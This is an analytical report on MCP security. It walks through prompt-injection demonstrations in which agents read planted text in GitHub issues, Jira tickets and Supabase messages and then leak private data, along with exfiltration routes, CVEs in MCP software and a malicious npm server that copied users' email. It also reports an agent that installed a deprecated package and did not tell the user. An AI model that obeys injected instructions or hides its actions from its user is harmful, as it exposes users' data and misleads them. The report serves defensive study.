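MCP changed who could be exposed to prompt injection and who could fix it, and Willison made much of this argument himself. His June 2025 post *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* lists three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private information, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. He had collected 14 examples of data theft by prompt injection in products such as ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, all from before March 2025. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out.

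They could do that because one company controlled the whole product. With MCP, no single company can block every way for data to leave a set of tools that a user has combined. One server may even supply all three abilities, as the GitHub server did in a later demonstration by Invariant Labs. In his August 2025 talk, *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison complained that MCP "outsources security decisions to our end users", and he didn't think it reasonable to expect users to make them.

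OpenAI's response in 2023 suggests that a central gatekeeper isn't a complete solution. A gatekeeper also limits people's freedom to connect a stranger's tool, which is a large part of what made MCP attractive. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion compared MCP with the web, where browsers deliberately stop one site from interfering with another and companies negotiate their integrations privately. The commenter argued that applying the same rules to MCP would either make it nearly useless or let a few large companies control which tools people could use.

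The second half of the reply, that MCP hid the descriptions from users, is weaker. ChatGPT plugins could already give users one description and the model another. The protocol also delivers the full text to the host, so hiding it was the choice of companies such as Cursor's developer. Willison quoted the specification's recommendation that applications should make clear which tools the model can use, and he urged developers to treat that "should" as a "must".

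His argument therefore excuses only some failures. Nobody had a reliable way to stop a model from following malicious text, with or without MCP. But hosts could still show the whole input of a call, keep a scroll bar visible and warn users when a description changed. Willison himself wrote that rug pulls "can at least be prevented" by such warnings. Beurer-Kellner said in April 2025 that neither Claude nor Cursor gave one. At least these two well-known hosts, then, adopted MCP before they had a fairly basic safeguard.

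### From demonstration to "real-world example"

In all of these attacks, the researchers wrote the malicious text, connected the server and acted as the victim. A single success proves that an attack is possible, and the published accounts explain how it works. These demonstrations were valuable in April 2025, when a developer might reasonably have assumed that a tool was harmless until someone used it.

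The posts don't show how often the attacks would succeed, which would take many repeated trials across models to measure. Invariant Labs didn't report how many times it tried each attack or how many attempts failed. Its only test of different wordings was to keep the ones that worked for its WhatsApp message. In one post, it also named Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation company Zapier as susceptible, although both experiments in that post used Cursor. Later tests made this broader claim more credible, since Trail of Bits and Rehberger both got similar results in Claude Desktop, and Rehberger also got them in GitHub Copilot.

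The demonstrations do not show that anyone lost data, though later writers have sometimes been unclear about this. *MCPGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting flaws in MCP servers, calls the WhatsApp attack a "notable real-world example" and attributes it to a malicious WhatsApp project. The malicious server was a separate one belonging to the researchers, and the WhatsApp server was trusted. The NSA's list of real-world issues includes the same experiment. A reader counting such mentions could easily mistake one staged attack for several incidents.

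## Demonstrations of connectors with too much access

Tool poisoning requires a malicious server, but a legitimate server with accurate tool descriptions can also leak data, because it passes on text that strangers wrote. How much leaks depends on the permissions that the server, or connector, has in the account it links to. In mid-2025, researchers demonstrated such leaks with connectors for GitHub, Atlassian and Supabase.

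### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub released its own MCP server on 4 April 2025, after working with Anthropic to rewrite an earlier one (GitHub, 2025). Seven weeks later, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used the server to extract the contents of private repositories (Invariant Labs, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025).

The attack relied on issues, the notes in which people report bugs or request changes. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository. The researchers set up a test account with one public repository, containing a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones. They then played both the attacker and the victim:

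1. As the attacker, they opened an issue on the Pac-Man repository. In it they praised the project, regretted that its author was not better known, and asked for a chapter about the author, drawn from the README files (introductory documents) of all the author's repositories.
2. As the account's owner, they asked Claude Desktop to look at the open issues in the Pac-Man repository.
3. The agent requested the issues through the GitHub server, which returned them, including the planted one.
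4. The agent followed the planted instructions. It used the same server, and the same access to the account, to read the private repositories.
5. It put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to a repository's files, on the public Pac-Man repository. Anyone could read it there.

The pull request contained details of the owner's private repositories, salary and plan to move to South America. Willison's post *GitHub MCP Exploited* quotes the planted issue, which reads like a clumsy suggestion from a fan and contains no suspicious code for a scanner to detect.

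### Which part was at fault

Invariant Labs called this a critical vulnerability affecting the GitHub server, but explained in the same post that the server's code has no flaw. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reported that the attack used no bug in the server. The server fetched what the agent requested, and GitHub's permission checks correctly allowed it because the owner had given the agent access to the private repositories. In the Asana exposure of June 2025, by contrast, a bug in the server let some customers' data reach others.

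The failure was in the model, which treated a stranger's request as if it came from the owner. The model was Claude 4 Opus, then very new, so the researchers argued that safety training alone wouldn't solve the problem. They also claimed that the attack affects any agent that uses the GitHub server, whatever its model. Their experiments focused on Claude Desktop and didn't establish this, although no model at the time could reliably ignore planted instructions.

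Their conclusion was that the problem lay in the architecture of the whole system and that GitHub alone couldn't fix it by changing the server. This was partly right. GitHub later added several protections to the server, and they would have affected this attack very differently:

- In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began checking tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This makes it harder to steal credentials, but a salary or a plan to move abroad isn't a credential.
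- In December 2025, GitHub (2025) made the server strip invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. The planted issue was in plain, visible English, so it would have passed.
- The December release also introduced an optional "lockdown mode", in which the agent receives content in public repositories only from people who have permission to change the code. This would probably have stopped the attack, because the attacker had no such permission.

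Lockdown mode also hides genuine bug reports from strangers, and reading those reports is a large part of why the owner of a public project wants an agent.

### A help desk and a database

On 19 June 2025, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger of the security company Cato Networks published *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which demonstrates a similar attack on Atlassian, whose products include the Jira help desk. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing instructions for a model. When a support engineer used Claude Sonnet to process the ticket through Atlassian's MCP server, the model followed the instructions with the engineer's permissions and wrote internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it without ever connecting to the server.

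Atlassian had launched the server in May, promising that it worked "all while keeping data secure", as quoted in Willison's post on the Cato attack. In the demonstration, the agent stayed within the engineer's permissions but followed instructions from an outsider who had none of them. In an undated note to customers, Atlassian describes the use of MCP clients as "customer-elected" and recommends least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

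The third demonstration involved Supabase, a database service popular with people who build apps quickly with AI help. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes General Analysis, the security company that discovered the vulnerability. The company's example was a business that kept its customer support messages in the same database as its secrets.

The database used row-level security, a set of rules about which rows of a table each kind of user can see. Pomerium, a company that sells access-control software, lists the roles. Customers could create only their own tickets and messages. Support staff could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. The developer's agent connected under a role called `service_role`, which is exempt from the rules and can run any command on any table. The attack went like this:

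1. The attacker submitted a support ticket containing instructions addressed to the model in Cursor. They told it to read a table named `integration_tokens` and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
2. The database stored this text like any other customer message.
3. The developer asked Cursor to list the latest support tickets.
4. The agent queried the database through the Supabase server and received the attacker's text along with the other messages.
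5. Following the instructions, it read the private table and inserted the contents into the ticket, where the attacker could see them.

Supabase responded on 16 September in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). The company said it had no reports of customers losing data through MCP, and it denied that MCP bypasses row-level security. It was right that the exemption from row-level security comes from the database role, not the protocol. But it also acknowledged that the server had run with higher privileges in this case, so the row-level security rules did not protect the private table.

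Supabase acknowledged in its response that its defences had reduced the risk without removing it. It had wrapped query results in warnings to the model not to follow any commands in the results, and had tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It had also experimented with using models to detect dangerous content. Its main advice was never to connect an agent to a production database, which holds real customers' data.

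The advice is sound, but the people most exposed may be the least able to follow it. The response's author at first wanted to call the demonstration's set-up unrealistic, then realised that many people who build apps by prompting a model have no separate test database. They develop on the live one and have no security team to object.

### The lethal trifecta as a test

Willison's "lethal trifecta" also works as a test for any set of tools, which passes if it lacks at least one of the three abilities (access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out). Willison argues that people who combine their own tools can stay safe only by never having all three together.

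| Set-up | Private data | Text from strangers | Way to send data out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub server with access to public and private repositories | Private repositories | Issues on the public repository | Pull requests on the public repository | Fails |
| Email server that can read and send | The mailbox | Any incoming email | Outgoing email | Fails |
| Supabase server in read-only mode, with no other tools | The whole database | Support messages | None | Passes |

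The Supabase set-up passes because the agent can't write the stolen tokens back into the ticket. The attacker's text still reaches the model, which may follow the instructions in it and read the private table, but the result then appears only on the developer's screen.

How stolen data reaches the attacker depends on the host as well as the server. If the host displays images from the web, the planted text can instruct the model to include an image in its answer and put the stolen tokens in the image's web address. When the host tries to load the image, it sends that address, including the tokens, to the attacker's computer. A link can do the same if the user clicks it. Supabase warned that prompt injection was still its main concern in read-only mode.

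The test also covers only theft. An agent that can change records but can't send anything out might still follow a stranger's instruction to delete them. It might also give its user a false answer, which requires no access to private data.

A filter that catches most attacks isn't enough to pass Willison's test. He argues that stopping 95% of attacks is a failure by the standards of web security, because an attacker can keep changing the wording until one gets through. This is a good reason to count a set-up as unsafe when a determined attacker might target it. But the test doesn't measure how likely an attack is, and some very useful products fail it, including almost any assistant that can both read and send email.

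### Two safe servers in one session

A set-up that passes can fail as soon as the user adds another server. Suppose the developer with the read-only Supabase server also installs one that fetches web pages. On its own, the second server passes too, because it has no private data to send. But it can bring in hostile text, and it can send information out, because a site's owner can see the address of each page the agent requests.

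With both servers connected, an attacker can write a support message telling the agent to read the `integration_tokens` table and then fetch a page at the attacker's site, with the tokens added to the end of the address. The attacker then reads the tokens in the site's visitor log. The attack works even with read-only mode on and working, and with no bug in either server. Neither developer could have known what the other server would do in that session.

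The developer of a fetching tool can limit which addresses it opens, but effective limits are difficult to design. Anthropic's web-fetching tool for Claude, which is part of the assistant rather than an MCP server, refused addresses that the model had made up. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that it did accept links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Ayush Paul described an attack that used a website disguised as a login system for AI assistants, with a link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude spelled out its user's name by following the links one letter at a time, and the attack also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched.

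Sometimes the host application already has access that an attack needs and the server lacks. Snyk Labs (2025) discusses an attack, published by Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs on 1 August 2025, in which text planted in Jira could compromise Cursor. As a code editor, Cursor could already work with the developer's files. A user who considered only what the installed servers can do would overlook that access.

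### The same injection with two tokens

Access limits work even when the model is fooled. Without them, a developer with one public and 19 private GitHub repositories might give the server a single token covering all 20. If a stranger then opens an issue like the one in the GitHub demonstration, the agent can read the 19 private README files and publish what it finds in the public repository, leaking information from up to 19 private projects.

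If the token covers only the public repository, the injection still succeeds and the model attempts the same 19 reads, but GitHub refuses them all. The number of exposed private repositories therefore falls from 19 to zero. The agent may still open a strange pull request, but that request can contain only information that was already public.

The number of repositories a token covers matters less than whether it covers both public and private ones. A token for one public and one private repository would still expose the private one. A token for only the 19 private repositories would resist this attack, since strangers can't open issues there. But if the developer loads that token and a second token for the public repository into the same session, the agent can again access all 20, and the private ones are exposed again.

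Even a token limited to the public project's repository could let a stranger's instructions lead the agent to damage that project, if the token includes write permission. A read-only token prevents this, but then the agent can't submit a fix for the bug it has read about.

Invariant Labs recommended a more flexible version of the same idea, using its own Guardrails software, which checks each call as the agent works. Once the agent has used one repository, the software blocks calls to any other for the rest of the session. The developer can keep the broad token and choose a different repository each session, but the rule also blocks legitimate work that involves two repositories, such as updating a program and the library it depends on.

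### Whether users had chosen the risk

In *GitHub MCP exploited*, a Hacker News discussion of the demonstration, the commenter losvedir doubted that it was much of an attack. The commenter argued that people should assume an agent may do anything its credentials permit, and that GitHub already let users create a token limited to a single repository.

The two demonstrations are poor evidence that people adopted MCP before anyone had built ways to limit access. GitHub opened "fine-grained" tokens, which can be limited to selected repositories, to all its users in October 2022, two years before MCP existed (GitHub, 2022). It declared them fully supported on 18 March 2025, ten weeks before the demonstration (GitHub, 2025). The instructions for its MCP server in mid-2025 also explained how to turn off groups of tools, and version 0.5.0 offered a read-only mode. Supabase's documentation already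 recommended read-only access to a single project when Willison wrote about the attack in July.

The demonstrations are better evidence that the safer choices took more effort and didn't suit everyone. Fine-grained tokens didn't work for people contributing to open-source projects they had no formal connection with, or for anyone who needed one token for several organisations. Turning off groups of tools didn't limit access to particular repositories, because a tool that reads files can read them in every repository the token covers. General Analysis used the server's default settings in the Supabase demonstration. As of 2026, Supabase recommends read-only mode but still leaves users to turn it on by adding a setting to the server's address.

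In a guide to the hosted version of its server, GitHub advertised that users could sign in once through OAuth, with "scopes handled for you". Scopes are the permissions attached to a token. This is easier and avoids leaving a token in a file on the user's computer, but the user no longer has to decide what the token should cover. By January 2026, the hosted server requested extra permissions only when a tool needed them (GitHub, 2026).

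The commenter's argument also assumes that users understood what they were agreeing to. Someone who gives an agent a broad token has accepted that the agent may make mistakes with it, but may not have agreed to let it follow instructions from anyone who can post a bug report. A developer could reasonably believe that asking for a summary of public issues puts only public information at risk.

The other form of the objection is that users can refuse tool calls. Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each call by default, so the owner in the GitHub demonstration could have refused to let it read the private repositories. Invariant Labs wrote that many users choose "Always Allow" instead but gave no figures, and DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes this as the researchers' suspicion.

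It's easy to see why people would choose to skip approvals. In the example with 20 repositories, an agent that reads one file at a time needs at least 21 approvals: one for the issues, 19 for the private README files and one for the pull request. At ten such requests a day, someone would have to judge at least 210 calls, nearly all of them harmless on an ordinary day. Supabase advised its customers to keep approvals on but warned that fatigue "will happen".

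Anthropic later measured how well people review permission requests, in a study of 1,053 paid developers that Willison discussed in August 2026. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of participants refused it. "Auto mode" in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, in which software decides whether to allow an action, would have blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default on most plans. The participants may also have been less careful than they would be with their own accounts, but the difference would have to be extreme for human approval to be a strong safeguard.

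Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try planted instructions against Claude Code in July 2026, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent tests. He doubted that auto mode could catch a project whose instructions tell the agent to install an ordinary-looking package that steals data.

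He preferred ChatGPT's "Lockdown Mode", which OpenAI had released in June 2026 to restrict the network requests an attacker could use to send data out. The model can still be fooled, but the protection doesn't depend on the user or another model noticing the attack. The mode makes ChatGPT less useful, and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described it as a tool for people at unusually high risk, "not meant for everyone".

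## Flaws found in MCP software

Tool poisoning and the connector attacks work only if a model follows an attacker's instructions. MCP software has also had ordinary bugs that give attackers access without deceiving a model. Soria Parra's defence, that much of MCP's security trouble comes from language models, doesn't apply to these bugs. Programmers have known for many years how to prevent most of them.

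Researchers usually register a flaw in MCP software as a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a numbered entry in a public catalogue of software flaws. Many entries have a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10 based on how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do. The score doesn't reflect how many people use the program or whether anyone has attacked it.

### A login address that ran commands

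In the first half of 2025, Claude Desktop, Cursor and many other hosts could connect only to local servers. A free program called mcp-remote got around this limit by running as a local server and passing the host's messages on to a remote one. Cloudflare, Auth0 and Hugging Face all featured it in guides for developers.

On 9 July 2025, a security company disclosed a flaw in the program, CVE-2025-6514, with a CVSS score of 9.6. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains how a malicious remote server could use it to run commands on the user's machine. (RCE stands for remote code execution.) The attack went as follows:

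1. The user added the malicious server's address to the host's configuration file, and the host started mcp-remote.
2. The program contacted the server, which replied that the user had to log in.
3. The program asked for the address of the login page. An honest server would have supplied an ordinary web address, but this one supplied text with a command inside it.
4. To open the page in the user's browser, mcp-remote handed the text to a common software library. On Windows, that library used PowerShell, the system's command language, which ran the hidden command.

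The user didn't have to call a tool or even type a message, because all this happened while the host was connecting.

JFrog's researchers needed several attempts to get full control on Windows. They first supplied the location of the Windows calculator instead of a web address, and the calculator opened. But they couldn't pass instructions to the program this way, so the method was of little use to an attacker. They then put a command inside a web address, but the software replaced each space with a code, which broke longer commands. Finally, they began the text with an address type that doesn't exist. The software then left the spaces unchanged, and they could run any command. On macOS and Linux, they could start programs but had little control over what those programs did.

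Connecting to a legitimate server could also be dangerous if the connection was unencrypted, because someone on the same local network could intercept it and substitute the malicious reply.

The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer, Glen Maddern, fixed it in 0.1.16. JFrog reserved the CVE number on 23 June, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), and the flaw became public 16 days later, when users could already install the fix.

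The bug was in the login process, which MCP had added to make remote servers safer. Part of the code came from the official TypeScript SDK, which accepted the server's login address without rejecting dangerous types. Other programs had similar flaws. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* demonstrates a malicious login address that opened the calculator through Claude Code, and Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* describes a related flaw in Visual Studio Code and Windsurf, another AI code editor. The Model Context Protocol security guidance now requires clients to accept only ordinary web addresses and forbids them to open an address through a command language. These rules are easy to follow and don't depend on how a model behaves.

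### From 437,000 downloads to 437,000 victims

People had downloaded mcp-remote more than 437,000 times by the time the flaw was disclosed, according to BeyondMachines. RedGem used the figure in its headline, *Critical mcp-remote Vulnerability Enables Remote Code Execution, Impacting 437,000+ Downloads*, although some of those downloads may have been of versions without the flaw. Docker went further in *MCP Horror Stories*, a series that promotes its own security products, and presented the flaw as having compromised 437,000 environments. It described the stories as "documented cases" of successful attacks on real organisations and developers.

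JFrog documented no such attacks. It wrote that full remote code execution had been achieved "in a real-world scenario" for the first time, but it meant that its researchers had attacked a real product. They opened a calculator and created a text file on a test machine.

The official record doesn't settle whether anyone else used the flaw. MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) includes an assessment that lists exploitation as "none", but the assessor entered it 24 minutes after the record went public. A flaw report can establish that a bug existed, which versions had it and whether a fix is available, but showing that somebody used the bug takes other evidence, such as a victim's logs or a stolen file.

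### The Inspector without a password

The second case is the MCP Inspector, Anthropic's official tool for testing servers. It has a page that the developer opens in a browser and a program, the proxy, that starts the server under test. Until version 0.14.1, the proxy didn't check who was sending it requests, and a request could contain any command.

Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, showed that an ordinary web page could reach the proxy even though it ran on the developer's own computer. In one scenario, a developer follows Anthropic's quickstart guide and runs `mcp dev`, which starts the Inspector automatically. The developer then opens a malicious blog post, and code in the page sends a request to 0.0.0.0, an address that some browsers treat as the user's own computer. The browser should block this request but doesn't, because of a weakness that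 Lumelsky says is 19 years old. The proxy receives the request and runs the attacker's command.

Lumelsky, of Oligo Security, also found Inspectors that anyone could reach over the internet. An attacker could take over the machines running them without luring anybody to a web page.

Anthropic first received a report of the problem on 26 March 2025, the same day OpenAI announced its support for MCP. Oligo reported it independently on 18 April. The public entry, CVE-2025-49596, appeared on 13 June, 79 days after the first report. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable, who probably made the first report.

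In version 0.14.1, Anthropic made the proxy refuse requests from unknown websites and require a secret token that it creates for each session. Lumelsky compares the token to the one in Jupyter, a much older tool for running code in a browser, so the safeguard was well known. The Inspector is therefore good evidence for the claim about order, because the protocol's official documentation was directing developers to a tool without a basic login while the largest AI companies were adopting the protocol.

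The Inspector flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4 and the mcp-remote flaw has 9.6, but the two scores aren't comparable. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) gives the Inspector's score on version 4.0 of the scale, while INCIBE-CERT's *CVE-2025-6514* gives mcp-remote's on version 3.1. Fewer people probably used the Inspector, since it is only for people who build servers, but their computers often hold their employers' passwords and code.

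### Cursor and the reference servers

Cursor also had flaws in how it handled MCP servers during 2025. One, CVE-2025-54136, involved the command that starts a local server. After a Cursor user approved a harmless command, someone who shared the project could replace it, and Cursor would run the new command without asking again. This is a rug pull that changes a command instead of a tool description, and it does not involve the model.

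*Rogue MCP servers can take over Cursor's built-in browser* (*CSO*, November 2025) describes another attack. A malicious server could add code to the browser inside Cursor and replace a website's login page with a copy that sent the user's password to the attacker. The user first had to install the malicious server, which could already do a lot of damage if it ran locally, but the fake page could also capture passwords that weren't stored on the computer.

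The reference servers that Anthropic published as examples also had bugs. RedGem lists two from mid-2025, CVE-2025-53109 and CVE-2025-53110. Both affected the Filesystem server, which is supposed to restrict a model to folders the user has chosen, and could give access to files elsewhere.

The Model Context Protocol project's security policy describes these servers as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions", and the project doesn't accept vulnerability reports about them. The warning is reasonable for sample code, but the servers worked and many people installed them.

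### The dispute over how local servers start

In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued that one of MCP's most serious flaws was in its design. To start a local server, a host runs a command, such as one that tells Python to run `myapp.py`. The official SDKs accept any command and pass it to the operating system. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run. The company's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" and claims that every developer who builds on the SDKs "unknowingly inherits this exposure".

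Anthropic's position is known only secondhand. OX reported that the company called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a rival security tool, gives a fuller version of the reply, in which Anthropic told OX that this was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and that "this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* treats only the word "expected" as on the record, and Anthropic didn't answer VentureBeat's request for comment.

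The fuller reply is at least consistent with the Model Context Protocol security policy, under which the SDKs don't protect a client and a local server from each other.

Whether the design is dangerous depends on who can choose the command:

| Who can set the launch command | Example | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer, who writes it into the program | OX's own example of intended use | Nothing |
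| The user, on the user's own computer | Editing Claude Desktop's configuration file | Nothing, unless the attacker persuades the user to enter a harmful command |
| Customers of an online service | Letta | Control of the service's computers |
| Anyone who can reach the program | LangFlow; the Inspector before 0.14.1 | Control of the computer it runs on |
| An agent that can edit the configuration file | Windsurf | Control of the user's computer, by way of prompt injection |

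In the first two rows, the person choosing the command could run it without MCP. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* summarises a reply to OX from another security company, ARMO, which argued that starting a local server is no more dangerous than installing an npm package. ARMO's argument holds for those two rows, so OX's claim about every developer is wrong. It fails for the other three rows, where the command comes from someone who shouldn't be able to run programs on that computer.

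OX Security found real products in each of those rows and describes them in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, let any visitor obtain a session token without logging in and then submit a launch command. Its developers intended it to run locally, but OX found more than 915 copies open to the internet, so the people who exposed them share the blame. OX reported the problem on 11 January 2026, and the maintainers didn't acknowledge it directly until 18 March.

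Letta, a platform for building agents with memory, offered only remote MCP servers in its menus, but its backend still accepted a local one if someone edited the request by hand. OX did this and ran commands on Letta's live systems.

An attack on Windsurf does require deceiving a model. A user copies a prompt from a malicious website, which serves different text to Windsurf. The agent follows that text and adds a server to its configuration file, and Windsurf runs the server's command without asking the user. OX calls this "zero-click", although the user has to visit the site and copy the prompt. Cursor told OX that its users must accept any such edit. Windsurf could also have required approval, regardless of what the SDK allowed.

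Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, is the hardest case for Anthropic. Its developers knew about the risk and allowed only certain commands, including `npx`, which people use to download and start many MCP servers. OX got past the filter in one step because `npx` has an option that runs any other command. The flyingpenguin post treats this as proof that developers can't be expected to solve the problem themselves.

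The same case shows a weakness in one of OX's proposed remedies, a list of permitted commands built into the SDKs. To be useful, the list would have to include `npx` or Python, and either can run almost anything. Letting users choose only from complete commands written in advance, as OX also suggested, would be much safer, but they could no longer add whatever server they like. OX also proposed a setting, off by default, that developers would have to turn on before accepting arbitrary commands. It wouldn't protect a program whose developer had turned it on, but it would alert the developer to the danger and require very little effort.

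Anthropic didn't adopt any of these proposals. After OX's first report, it updated its security guidance to recommend caution with stdio adapters, according to flyingpenguin. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* describes the change similarly.

"Design-level flaw" is too strong, because a program that starts local servers has to run commands, and most of the faults OX found were in products that let outsiders choose those commands. But Anthropic's phrase "secure default" is also hard to defend. When so many separate teams misuse part of an SDK in the same way, the SDK's maker could reasonably be expected to add a warning in the code itself.

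OX ran commands on six live platforms, which is strong evidence about those six. But its figure of 200,000 vulnerable servers is an estimate, and its figure of 150 million downloads includes repeated and automated ones. SecurityWeek reports that OX's work led to patches for more than ten serious vulnerabilities, but OX's own table lists ten products, with only three marked as patched (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT) and two under the same CVE number.

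### The same mistake in five organisations

Some kinds of flaw kept appearing after 2025. Stanciuc reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (October 2026) that five organisations had fixed flaws in their MCP servers that allowed server-side request forgery. In this attack, an outsider gets a server to send a request that the outsider couldn't send directly.

Suppose a company runs an MCP server that fetches documents from addresses supplied by an agent and returns their contents. If the server doesn't check the address, someone who controls the agent's request can supply one that works only inside the company's network, such as the address of an internal administration page or of a service that cloud providers use to give passwords to their customers' programs. The company's firewall won't block the request, because it comes from inside the network.

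Google's case was CVE-2026-14540, which affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of its MCP Toolbox for Databases and has a severity score of 8.0. Google's fix checks where each address really leads and lets operators block ranges of addresses. JPMorgan Chase had a server with two tools for fetching documentation. One checked each address against a list of approved sites, but the other fetched any address it received. The bank had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so it seems to have introduced the flaw itself. The other three were the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

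Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, found all five. In May 2026 he had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. The five cases fit his prediction, but they can't show how common the flaw is, because he went looking for it and the report doesn't give the number of servers where he found nothing. Request forgery is much older than MCP, but MCP servers commonly fetch things on request, so their developers have many chances to make this mistake. Mohiuddin said five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, had unresolved findings.

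### Servers that nobody will repair

Fixes also depend on somebody maintaining the software. Anthropic archived its older reference servers in May 2025, with a notice that they would get no more security updates. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, describes what happened next, based on research by the security company Glow Labs.

Glow Labs studied records of real sessions with AI coding agents and found that the agents were still installing abandoned MCP servers. A developer might ask for "a GitHub MCP" without naming a package, and in one such case the agent chose Anthropic's abandoned server over the one GitHub maintains. The old name had probably appeared often in the model's training data. Glow Labs attributed 98% of the cases to agents choosing the old package themselves and the other 2% to users who asked for it by name. It looked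 only at sessions where an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake.

The researchers also found four serious flaws in the abandoned servers. The worst was in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker who gets the agent to read hostile text can make the server start any program in place of the browser. The developer's approval for web browsing is enough for that program to run.

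Glow Labs reported the flaw, and the maintainers closed the report as out of scope because the server was no longer maintained. They said they would consider marking the package as deprecated on npm, which would show users a warning but wouldn't prevent installation. A low count of CVEs can mean that nobody is accepting reports. None of the four flaws has a CVE number, so a company that checks its software against the CVE catalogue won't find them.

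No known attack has yet used these flaws, but attacks remain possible because many systems still fetch the deprecated packages. npm has recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of these packages since July 2025, though many were probably automated, and five of the packages are among its 100 most downloaded for MCP.

A warning may not help much when an agent installs the software. In one session, the agent looked up the package on npm and got the message "This package is deprecated." It installed the package anyway and didn't tell the user.

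## Malicious servers and breaches that affected users

Most of the attacks described so far took place on researchers' own accounts and test machines. Only a few publicly documented events in 2025 involved real users of MCP. The best documented are an accidental leak at Asana, a malicious email server called postmark-mcp and a flaw at the hosting service Smithery. Of these, only the postmark-mcp case had a known attacker. Clearer cases of harm followed in 2026.

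### Asana's leak between customers

Asana, which sells software that companies use to track projects and tasks, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could ask AI assistants about their work. On 4 June it discovered a bug in the server that could show one company's data to users at another. UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes Asana's notice to customers, reports that the bug had apparently been there since the release. Data could therefore have leaked for up to 34 days.

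Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers and lists task details, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. "Affected" probably means only that someone at the customer company had used the server, since those were the customers Asana notified.

Neither UpGuard nor Lyons, who covered the bug for The Register, reported any sign that people had seen another company's data, but Asana couldn't rule it out. It asked customers to check what they had recently fetched with the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs, and it offered them logs to help. Such data may be hard to find, because an assistant that receives another company's task along with the user's own may work it into a summary, where nobody would recognise it.

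Asana shut the server down, fixed the bug and restored the service on 17 June. It also reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of Asana's status messages, shows that the company described the shutdown on 5 June as "maintenance" and did not use the word "bug" until 16 June, the day it notified customers and 12 days after it found the problem. UpGuard called the company's transparency "commendable", which seems too favourable given the delay.

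Asana's incident report didn't explain the coding error, so it's unclear whether MCP made it more likely. Any online service, even one without an AI assistant, has to keep its customers' data separate.

### How postmark-mcp stole email

Postmark is a service that businesses use to send emails such as receipts and password resets. In September 2025, the security company Koi found that an MCP server bearing Postmark's name was copying its users' mail to a stranger. Koi called it the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world. The attack had four stages:

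1. The publisher copied Postmark's genuine server from GitHub and put it on npm under the same name. Postmark later explained that it had never published its own server on npm, so someone searching there would not have found a genuine one beside the fake.
2. People installed the package. Its first 15 versions worked properly, and the publisher used his real name and had other legitimate projects.
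3. On 17 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, he released version 1.0.16 with one extra line of code. It added his address to the BCC field of every outgoing email, so he received a copy that the other recipients couldn't see.
4. The server ran with the permissions its users had given it. It could already send their email, so the publisher didn't need to steal a password or exploit a software flaw.

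This was a rug pull in the server's code, with the tool's description unchanged. Approving each email wouldn't have helped, because the model wrote a normal call with the right recipient and the server added the extra address afterwards. The model received an ordinary report of success. The theft didn't depend on the model, although The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* describes the new line as an instruction to agents.

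Koi's software flagged the new version. OSV, a public database that covers malicious packages, listed the package in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) on 26 September, nine days after the harmful update. The publisher didn't answer Koi's questions, but he deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but copies already installed kept forwarding mail. Postmark told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

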